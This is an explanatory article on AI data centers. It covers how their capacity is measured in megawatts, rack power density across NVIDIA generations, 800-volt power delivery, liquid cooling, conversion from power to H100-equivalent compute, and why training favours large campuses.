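# AI data center size, power density and the growth of total AI compute

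## What an AI data center is and how its size is measured

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of these sites, puts the biggest one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts (kW), and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Companies and analysts measure a site's size by its power because power determines how many chips it can run. Floor area is a poor guide because a cabinet of AI chips can draw ten times as much power as a conventional one in the same space.

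AI companies use these sites for training and inference. Training produces a model. Thousands of chips work in step, often for weeks, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Inference is running a finished model to answer a request or do a task. One chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, a trillionth as many, but ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users.

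### From the chip to the substation

The smallest unit is the AI chip, a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. NVIDIA, the largest supplier, calls its chips GPUs (graphics processing units), after the graphics cards they descend from. Google calls its chips TPUs, and Amazon calls its chips Trainium. At full load, an AI chip needs roughly a kilowatt, as much as a small microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

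A server contains several of these chips along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network cards. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server has eight H100s, the dominant AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kW, according to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*.

Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall. In NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72, the whole rack works as one computer. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide describes 18 trays that each hold four Blackwell GPUs and two CPUs, and nine trays of switches that link all 72 GPUs through a backplane of copper cable. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts. Liquid flows through manifolds along the height of the rack and across cold plates that cool the chips. The rack draws about 120 kW.

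A data center building holds hundreds of such racks. The units that shed the heat stand outside or on the roof, usually with a row of diesel generators in case the main power supply fails. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each building needs about 147 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database reaches that figure by comparing six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW. That is enough power for about 700 racks and 50,000 chips, as calculated below.

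A campus consists of several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, typically within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The Abilene campus covers 875 acres. Electricity reaches a campus through a substation, where transformers step down the high voltage from transmission lines. Connecting a site to the grid, including the necessary studies and equipment, is called interconnection. Some operators avoid waiting for interconnection by building power plants on site ("behind-the-meter" generation), though Epoch AI finds that even these sites almost always connect to the grid at some point. Abilene started with its own gas turbines and planned to expand using grid power.

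Ordinary cloud data centers, which long predate the AI boom, store files, host websites and run business software, mostly on CPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that they commonly draw around 10 kW per rack, compared with over 100 kW for an NVL72. Power per rack, or per unit of floor area, is called power density. Fans and air conditioning can remove the heat from a 10 kW rack, but at 100 kW the operator has to bring liquid to the chips.

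AI sites can also be farther from their users. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so the distance hardly matters for a chatbot, though it may for self-driving cars or video games. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that run very large cloud data centers, own many sites of both types.

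### What a megawatt figure refers to

A headline that gives a site "1 GW" can mean several different things, and the differences are large enough to spoil a comparison.

A data center's capacity can be announced, planned or operating. Announced capacity is what a company has said it will build, sometimes over many years and before it has a permit. Planned capacity, in a stricter sense, has permits or is under construction. Operating capacity has power and working chips today. Projects can shrink, stall or finish sooner than expected. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. xAI, however, brought its first Colossus site online in 122 days after being told the job would take two years. Epoch AI lists a future site only once construction has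 started and completion looks likely, so its data cover only the next two or three years. Sums of company announcements are not filtered this way, so they are not reliable forecasts. Even chips that a supplier has delivered are not yet operating capacity, because they still need to be installed, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out.

Then there is the question of which equipment the figure covers. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. The ratio between them is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

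**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. Companies more often publish an average PUE, based on energy use over a year, which is lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

Epoch AI gives the Abilene campus 824 MW of IT power, while Crusoe planned for 1.2 GW, which is probably the power of the whole facility. Multiplying 824 MW by 1.4 to convert IT power to facility power gives about 1.15 GW, so the two figures likely describe nearly the same campus.

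Data centers draw less power on average than their capacity because chips sit idle at times and equipment goes down for maintenance. Epoch AI estimates average draw at 60–80% of capacity. The 99 sites in its database have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, which suggests that they draw about 12 to 16 GW on average.

A megawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures how much it uses over time. A site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1 MWh, and a site that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 million MWh in a year. Seattle uses about 9 million MWh a year, which is why Epoch AI says Abilene needs as much electricity as Seattle. That comparison is between the data center's capacity and the city's average draw. Ostrovsky puts Seattle's peak draw nearer 1.7 GW, well above Abilene's capacity. Ostrovsky also estimates that a reply from a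 free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. About 1.7 billion such replies would use as much energy as a site drawing 1 GW uses in an hour.

### From power to compute

The reason to care about a site's power is what it implies about compute, the rate at which the site can do arithmetic. The two are linked by an identity:

**compute = IT power × operations per second per watt of IT power**

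An AI data center's computing capacity depends on its power capacity and its energy efficiency. The grid, the turbines and the buildings determine how much power it can use. Its energy efficiency depends on the chips and on how much other equipment has to run beside them. An outsider can estimate power capacity from cooling equipment and permits, and energy efficiency from the chips the owner buys.

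AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Eight-bit numbers are less precise than longer ones, but chips process them faster, and they are precise enough for much of today's training and inference.

A site with 1 GW of IT power can power about 480,000 of the Blackwell GPUs used in the GB200 NVL72 rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* page lists each GPU's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw for long, as 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover CPUs, memory, switches and storage, so each GPU accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 ≈ 2,090 watts of IT power.

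NVIDIA lists a speed of 720 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic per rack, or 10 per chip (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and that most AI work does not use. Without sparsity, each chip reaches 5 petaflops, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure. NVIDIA's sheet for the H100 lists 3.958 petaflops with sparsity, or 1.979 without it. One Blackwell chip therefore equals 5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 2.5 H100e, and the gigawatt comes to about 1.2 million H100e.

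The same gigawatt could instead power H100s. A DGX H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW for eight chips, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, which brings the figure to 1,454 watts per chip.

| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1,454 W | 2,088 W |
| Chips per GW of IT power | 688,000 | 479,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second, per chip | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
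| Operations per second per watt of IT power | 1.36 × 10¹² | 2.39 × 10¹² |
| H100e per GW of IT power | 688,000 | 1.21 million |

Each newer chip uses more power, so the site can run fewer of them, but it gets about 1.8 times the compute from the same electricity. Replacing old chips with new ones can therefore increase a site's compute without increasing its power use, provided the building can cool the denser racks.

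The overhead factor is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 implies that a rack draws about 132 kW. That matches what NVIDIA's power shelves can supply with half of them in reserve, but NVIDIA gives the rack's actual consumption as about 120 kW. At 120 kW, a gigawatt would power about 526,000 chips, or 1.3 million H100e. SemiAnalysis allows 1.87 kW per chip, including a share of cooling, which gives a similar result. So 1.2 million is a slightly cautious round figure. If the "1 GW" in a headline refers to facility power, though, the result drops to between 0.86 and 1.0 million.

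Epoch AI's estimates for real sites fall around the same ratio, with 1.24 million H100e per gigawatt at Abilene and 1.18 million at Colossus 2. This is a weak check, because Epoch AI often uses these same formulas to derive a site's compute from its power. An exception is the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic using its own Trainium chips. It has 1,037 MW but 818,000 H100e, or 0.79 million per gigawatt. New Carlisle ranks second in the world by IT power but third by compute, behind Abilene, which has less IT power.

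H100-equivalents are based on peak figures from data sheets, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for real performance. At its theoretical peak, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 hours. Real runs take far longer, partly because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish, and because companies seldom use a whole gigawatt for one run.

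The measure also leaves out memory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales notes that NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, yet the two chips count as nearly the same. Gains in 4-bit arithmetic are left out too. The GB300 rack is 50% faster than the GB200 at 4-bit (1,080 petaflops against 720, without sparsity), but its 8-bit speed is identical. These omissions matter a lot for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

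The name "GB200" can also cause errors. It properly refers to a module with two GPUs, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Writers on AI infrastructure express growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. For a doubling time of *d* months, the yearly factor is 2 raised to the power 12/*d*. Something that doubles every 10 months grows by 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3 times a year, and about 12 times in three years. Going the other way, Epoch AI finds that new compute, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. (Installed compute, the stock of all chips in existence, is a separate quantity and can grow at a different rate.)

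Converting between annual growth rates and doubling times is an easy way to catch mistakes. Epoch AI says the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year and also that it doubles every 2.7 years, but 40% a year would double it in about two years, and doubling in 2.7 years is only 29% a year. The slower rate is probably more accurate, since according to the same overview, NVIDIA's B200 (2024) does three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020), an improvement of 32% a year.

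Because the terms of the identity multiply, their growth factors do too. OpenAI tripled its data center power in 2024 and again in 2025, and its compute grew around fourfold each year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in power leaves a factor of 1.33 for better chips, again close to 30% a year. Nearly all the rest of the growth had to come from more electricity and more buildings to use it in.

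## Why AI racks draw so much power

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2,000 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs at least seven Rubins, before counting the memory for users' conversations.

GPUs that share a model cannot work independently. A model processes text in layers, and each layer starts from the output of the one before. When several GPUs share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can begin. Many models also divide their layers into "experts", sub-networks that each handle only some of the text. For each token (a piece of a word), the system picks a few experts, sends data to the chips that hold them and collects the results (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026,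 *Nvidia*). These exchanges repeat in layer after layer for every token, so the GPUs sit idle if the links between them are slow.

NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest link between GPUs, lets the 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 or its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, work as one computer. NVIDIA specifies 3,600 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions, compared with 256 for PCIe, the usual connection between parts of a server.

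At the speeds used to link GPUs, a signal in copper fades quickly. Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's data center business, told the trade publication DCD in March 2025 that the signal can travel only "a meter and a bit", and that this limit drives density. Optical fiber carries signals much farther, but each link needs a transceiver at both ends to convert between electrical signals and light, and transceivers use power. NVIDIA once designed a system called Ranger, as wide as a conference stage, with optical links between its GPUs. The optics used half the power, and NVIDIA never put the system into production. Its engineers have since tried to fit as many GPUs as possible within reach of copper, which means within one rack.

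Amazon and AMD also have rack-scale systems, and Google's TPUs worked at rack scale before the GB200 did (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026).

The need to pack GPUs densely could ease. NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang told DCD that the benefit of linking more GPUs this tightly probably fades somewhere beyond 1,000 to 5,000 of them, and that operators could then spread them over more racks. Copper's reach also shrinks as links get faster. Gilad Shainer, NVIDIA's head of networking, expected that reach to fall to almost nothing within about three years, when the speed of each lane doubles. Cheap, efficient optical links would remove the main reason for packing chips together.

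### Rack power by generation

The power density of conventional racks has changed slowly. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 800 data center owners and operators, found that the most common rack density is 4–5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade.

Borecraft's *Why 600kW GPU racks force the 800VDC power transition* (2026) gives about 40 kW for a rack of H100s, which matches four DGX H100 servers at 10.2 kW each. The GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kW, three times as much, because it has 72 GPUs instead of 32 and uses about 30% more power per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the rack.

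Power figures given before a product ships can be unreliable. In March 2025, an NVIDIA executive told DCD that the next rack, the GB300 NVL72, would draw no more power than the GB200. However, *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, puts its draw at about 150 kW.

Vera Rubin racks are now shipping in volume. They brought NVIDIA $20 billion in a single quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Press reports usually give the rack's power as 190 to 230 kW, depending on how hard the operator runs the GPUs. The cloud company Spheron traces both numbers to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. NVIDIA gives 227 kW at the highest setting, as a figure for planning power and cooling, not a prediction of what the rack will draw on a given workload.

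The number of GPUs per rack has stayed at 72 since the GB200, so rack power has risen only because each GPU and the equipment that serves it draw more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that NVIDIA raised the power rating of each Rubin GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kW, nearly twice a Blackwell's 1.2 kW.

### What Kyber is now

Kyber is NVIDIA's planned rack for Rubin Ultra, the GPU that follows Rubin. Huang announced it in March 2025 as a 600 kW rack for the second half of 2027, as DCD reported. Its name then was NVL576, which confused many people because it counts dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a GPU package. The design had 144 packages with four dies each. (NVIDIA briefly used the same way of counting for Vera Rubin, so the "NVL144" in older articles is the rack that NVIDIA now calls the NVL72.)

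In March 2026, NVIDIA showed a different version of its Kyber rack, with 36 compute blades instead of 72. Patel and colleagues count four GPU packages on each new blade, up from two, so the rack still holds 144. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing hardware, thought the rack had lost half its GPU density and wondered whether it was now a 300 kW rack. NVIDIA did not restate the rack's power.

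NVIDIA may have halved the amount of silicon in a Kyber rack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), NVIDIA replaced the four-die package with a two-die one around the end of June because the four-die version was hard to manufacture. A full Kyber rack would then have 288 dies.

The rack's power is therefore uncertain. TrendForce expected about 660 kW, but it published that estimate on June 25, at about the time of the reported change, so the estimate may not account for it. The two-die design might need less power. Vera Rubin also has two dies per package, and a rack with twice as many packages at the same power each would draw 2 × 227 = 454 kW. But Rubin Ultra could draw more power per package than Rubin, and 600 kW remains the only figure NVIDIA has announced.

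Kyber's release date is also in dispute. *Kyber Rack*, heise online's report from the March 2026 event, gives NVIDIA's official schedule as the second half of 2027. SemiAnalysis reported in July that Kyber had slipped to 2028 and blamed the midplane, a circuit board of nearly a square meter that replaces more than 20,000 cables between the GPUs and the switches. Trade analyses describe the board as having 78 layers, and signals degrade as layers are added. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that "our roadmap is intact", but did not say which version it meant. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), suppliers in Taiwan said a delay would probably not change the chip roadmap.

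Rubin Ultra can ship without the new rack because it also fits NVIDIA's existing 72-GPU design. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (late August 2026) lists Rubin Ultra among the 72-GPU racks for 2027, but forecasts that it will have a small share of shipments and describes its server architecture as unfinished. Most new NVIDIA racks in 2027 will therefore probably draw between 150 and 230 kW, and racks of 450 kW or more are unlikely to matter much before 2028.

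| Rack | GPUs | Power per rack | Power per GPU, including its share of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | none | 4–5 kW (most common) | – |
| Four DGX H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW | 1.3 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120 kW | 1.7 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 150 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190–227 kW | 2.6–3.2 kW |
| Kyber (planned) | 144 | 450–660 kW (estimates) | 3.1–4.6 kW |

### Getting the power in

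Electrical power is voltage times current, so at a fixed voltage a rack with five times the power needs five times the current. Inside today's racks, copper bars carry direct current at about 54 volts from the power shelves to the computers. For a 600 kW rack:

**600,000 W ÷ 54 V ≈ 11,100 amperes**

**600,000 W ÷ 800 V = 750 amperes**

A GB200 rack needs about 2,200 amperes at 54 volts and a Vera Rubin rack about 4,200. A conductor gives off heat equal to its resistance times the square of the current. Delivering the same power at 800 volts instead of 54 divides the current by 14.8, so the same piece of copper gives off about 1/220 as much heat (14.8² ≈ 220). In practice, engineers give up some of that reduction to use thinner conductors.

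NVIDIA, which promotes the change to 800 volts and sells the racks that need it, argues that 54-volt distribution starts to reach physical limits above 200 kW per rack. By its figures, a 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper bars, and its power shelves would fill up to 64 rack units, or about 2.8 meters, which is taller than the rack. NVIDIA also claims that running 800-volt direct current along the rows needs 45% less copper than today's 415-volt alternating current. TrendForce, however, finds that conventional power supplies can still handle the 225 kW of the current generation, Vera Rubin.

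The effect on a site's electricity use is small. NVIDIA claims an improvement of up to 5% from end to end, and some of that comes from removing conversion steps, so the 220-fold cut applies to a loss that was only a few percent of the total. Electricity typically arrives from the utility at medium voltage, such as 35,000 volts. In NVIDIA's description, transformers step it down to 415 volts, and it then passes through a backup power system and overhead conductors to the racks, where power shelves convert it to direct current. Each conversion wastes some energy as heat. In a full 800-volt site, a single conversion near the grid connection would replace most of these steps.

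The changeover to 800-volt power has barely started. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes three stages. The first is a separate power rack, due in the second half of 2026 and optional for Vera Rubin, that converts a building's existing alternating current to 800-volt direct current for the racks next to it. Larger units, due in 2027, will supply up to 2 MW to a whole row, enough for eight Vera Rubin racks or three 600 kW Kyber racks. Equipment that converts power for an entire site comes later and suits only new buildings. In 2025 NVIDIA expected full-scale production of 800-volt data centers in 2027, alongside Kyber, but TrendForce now expects wide use in 2028.

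Standards for 800-volt power are also unfinished. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft published a joint white paper in March 2026, and their working group had reached version 0.3 of one key specification by July, according to StorageReview. More than 80 companies are building equipment to that specification. A competing design called Mount Diablo supplies 800 volts using one conductor at +400 volts and another at −400. XPU.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V* reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft have adopted Mount Diablo, but few others have. NVIDIA acknowledges that safety, fault detection and electrician training still need work.

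Dense racks also cause sudden swings in power demand. During training, all the GPUs compute at once and then pause together to exchange data, so their demand rises and falls together. NVIDIA's Charlie Boyle told DCD that to cover the peaks, operators have often built 1.3 to 1.5 times the power capacity a rack needs. The extra capacity is unused the rest of the time. The GB300 has larger capacitors to absorb the swings. An 800-volt power rack that Lockwood examined has batteries for much the same purpose, to protect the electrical equipment upstream.

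### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. In an ordinary data center, fans pull cool air through the servers and push warm air out the back. The amount of heat the air carries away depends on how much air flows through the rack and how much it warms. Warming a cubic meter of air by 1°C takes about 1.2 kilojoules. If the air warms by 15°C, a 10 kW rack needs just over half a cubic meter of air per second, which fans can easily supply.

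Cooling a 120 kW rack with air takes 6.7 cubic meters of air per second. Through an unobstructed rack front of about 1.3 square meters, the air would move at 18 km/h, or 34 km/h for Vera Rubin at 227 kW. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so pushing ten times as much air through the same openings takes about a thousand times the power. The heat also comes from a few small pieces of silicon. Removing two kilowatts from a single GPU with air would take metal fins so large that the GPUs would be too far apart for the copper links to reach.

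Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms. Cooling a 120 kW rack takes about 1.9 liters of water per second if the water warms by 15°C.

Each chip sits against a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside. Coolant flows through the channels, absorbs the chip's heat and returns through pipes in the rack to a coolant distribution unit. A heat exchanger in that unit passes the heat to a separate water loop that serves the building. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt and debris out of the cold plates. The building's loop carries the heat to equipment outdoors. Dry coolers blow outside air over the pipes, cooling towers evaporate water, and chillers work like large refrigerators.

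The GB200 still has some fans, but liquid removes a little over 90% of its heat. Vera Rubin has no fans. Even the copper bar that carries its current needs liquid cooling, according to the engineering blog manishklach.

Vera Rubin can take in coolant at 45°C. Outside air is nearly always cooler than that, so dry coolers can often remove the heat without chillers, which use far more electricity. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona would need some for much of the year. Even a fully liquid-cooled site still has a smaller air-cooling system, which runs at a lower temperature, for its support equipment.

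### Where the power goes

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in a leading AI data center at peak operation. Epoch AI gets there by multiplying three ratios. A GB200 server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs alone. All the computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, because of network switches and management computers. For the peak PUE, Epoch AI takes 1.4. The product is 2.44, and 1 ÷ 2.44 is 41%. (The first two ratios multiply to the 1.74 that converts GPU power to IT power.)

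At a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2, the same calculation gives GPUs nearly half the power:

| Share of facility power | Peak PUE 1.4 | Peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% | 48% |
| Rest of the server (CPUs, memory, links) | 22% | 25% |
| Other computing equipment | 9% | 10% |
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 29% | 17% |

(The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, attributes about 60% of electricity use in data centers generally to servers, and around 75% in large sites optimized for AI. The first two rows of the table add up to 63% and 73%. The similarity is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because Brookings describes electricity use over time and Epoch AI describes a site at full load. Epoch AI also relies on NVIDIA's specifications for one generation of equipment, and the power needed for cooling varies a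 lot, with some types of chiller needing twice as much as others.

Each watt of GPU power therefore requires about 2.1 to 2.4 watts of facility power. Better cooling can reduce only the power in the last row. Eliminating it completely would give a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 a one-time gain of 40% in the computing equipment it could run.

### What density changes and what it does not

A site with 100 MW for its racks can power 10,000 10 kW racks, 830 GB200 racks or 440 Vera Rubin racks. Choosing Vera Rubin racks over 10 kW racks cuts the number of racks by a factor of more than 20, but it doesn't give a developer with a limited grid connection any more electricity.

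The floor area also falls, but proportionally less than the number of racks, because the power and cooling equipment takes up space too. DCD estimates that a GB200 rack and its support equipment take up a little more floor space than a single rack. The version of Kyber that NVIDIA first showed needs a second cabinet beside it for power and cooling, so its 600 kW works out to 300 kW per rack position. ABB, an electrical equipment maker, says infrastructure is starting to take up more space than computing in AI data centers. Shorter cables are a clearer benefit because they save money as well as space.

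Packing chips together does not make them more efficient. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200's generation (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Both racks have 72 GPUs, so any gain did not come from fitting more of them into a rack. The better chip explains part of it. NVIDIA rates a Rubin at 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic for training, against 10 for a Blackwell. That is 3.5 times the speed for about 1.9 times the rack power, or 1.85 times the arithmetic per watt. The rest of the claimed gain would have to come from faster memory and links, and from a workload that makes good use of them. Because it depends on the workload, the tenfold figure should not be used in forecasts as a general improvement in efficiency.

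Running racks at lower power density can get more work out of the same electricity. Vera Rubin has two settings, MaxP for the highest speed and MaxQ for the most work per watt. According to Hashrate Index, a rack draws about 230 kW at MaxP and 190 kW at MaxQ. With 2.3 MW, an operator can run ten racks at MaxP or twelve at MaxQ. NVIDIA says the twelve will do more work in total, but the operator has to buy two more racks of expensive GPUs. NVIDIA also claims that a site can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power if it adds warm-water cooling and software that moves unused power between racks. That figure is a vendor's best case, and it applies more to inference than to training, which keeps GPUs closer to full power.

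Density saves some power indirectly. Copper links avoid the electricity that optical transceivers would use, and GPUs waste less power when they spend less time waiting for data. A site with tightly linked racks can therefore do more useful work than one with the same chips spread far apart, even though both have the same peak compute and draw nearly the same power.

### Why old buildings struggle

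Most existing data centers cannot house these racks without major work. Donnellan and colleagues found that 76% of sites have no rack at 30 kW or above, and only 13% have one above 50 kW. Density is rising faster in a survey by the industry association AFCOM, where the average went from 16 kW in 2025 to 27 kW in 2026, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* The two surveys differ in their samples and questions, but even AFCOM's 2026 average is less than a quarter of what a GB200 rack draws.

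An old building may have enough total power for AI racks but the wrong equipment to distribute it. A hall with 1,000 racks at 5 kW each has 5 MW. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots the same amount to 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks. The hall could supply all 16 and have nearly all of its floor left over, but each would need about 45 times the power that the wiring brings to a rack today. The owner would also have to install coolant pipes, distribution units and new outdoor equipment, often while other customers' computers are running in the same building. Weight is another problem, since Hashrate Index puts a Vera Rubin rack at about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg), three and a half times as much as four DGX H100 servers.

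NVIDIA says its 800-volt power rack will work in existing buildings with no changes to their electrical systems. If so, the rack takes care of the conversion to 800 volts, but the building still has to deliver enough power to that location and remove the heat.

Still, 70% of respondents expect high-density construction or upgrades within 12 months, according to Uptime Institute (2026), which summarizes the same survey as Donnellan and colleagues. Most of them are planning for far less power per rack than an NVL72 draws. Uptime defines high density as starting at around 30 kW per rack, and the most common reason for it is ordinary business software.

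An older building can still do useful AI work with smaller systems. A hall built for 10–15 kW racks can hold one air-cooled DGX H100 server per rack. Fast links connect the server's eight GPUs, which is enough for models that fit within a single server. Models that need dozens of closely linked GPUs have to run elsewhere, usually in a building designed around liquid cooling.

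## Why training favors large campuses, and when it can be split between sites

One rack can hold a large model and answer requests with it, but training that model in a few months takes thousands of racks. The arithmetic in a training run is the product of four numbers:

**training operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a range of 17% to 55% for well-known models, with GPT-4 at about 34%. Take a site with 1.1 million H100e, slightly more than Abilene has, and run it at 35% for 90 days (7.78 million seconds):

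**1.1 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations**

This assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout. An H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so a 16-bit run at the same utilization would reach only 3 × 10²⁷.

As of October 2025, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a twelfth of what the example site could do, on roughly 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on 25,000 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. Running at 34% utilization for 90 days, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Many such totals are estimates because developers often don't publish them. Some of those in the data behind Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* are calculated from the hardware and how much the developer used it.

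Epoch AI also finds that the compute used in leading training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that has continued since Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would take around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would use most of the example site for three months. A company with 100,000 H100e would need more than two years for the same run, and a run started later on newer chips would finish long before it.

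### What the chips have to exchange

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the system computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust the model to improve its predictions. The system then makes the adjustment. Each step starts with the parameters from the previous one, so the steps have to happen in order, and the only way to use more chips is to divide the work within each step.

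Tensor parallelism splits a layer among several GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange data several times per layer, so engineers usually keep them in the same rack. Within a rack, a Blackwell GPU can move 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, which is nine times what it gets from the network between racks at Microsoft's newest sites.

Distance would make tensor parallelism between far-apart sites impractically slow, even with unlimited bandwidth. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, or 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Over that distance, a model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer would spend at least two seconds per pass waiting for signals to arrive.

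Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different block of layers, and each group passes its output to the next. This moves much less data than splitting each layer across GPUs, so the groups can sit in different racks, though some groups are idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement many times. Each copy processes its own part of the batch, and the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. They need to communicate only once per step, but they exchange a lot of data. KubeDojo's *Module 1.3*, a teaching text, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. Its gradient takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the usual method of averaging moves about 280 gigabytes per copy. At 25 gigabits per second, typical of an ordinary data center network, that would take 90 seconds, while the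 arithmetic in the same step might take one second.

Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the gradient and most of the added computation is wasted. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. A long run therefore needs a great many steps, and each has to finish in seconds.

### Delays and failures

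Because all the copies wait for one another, the slowest message limits the speed of the whole run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how the company's Fairwater data centers use two stories to reduce this delay, placing racks closer together with shorter cables between them. A single network at each site can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Broken links are a constant problem at that size. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It spreads traffic over many paths and routes around failures, so jobs survive faults that would once have stopped them. NVIDIA's competing design does something similar, and *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that delays rose by only 7% when 10% of the links inside the network failed.

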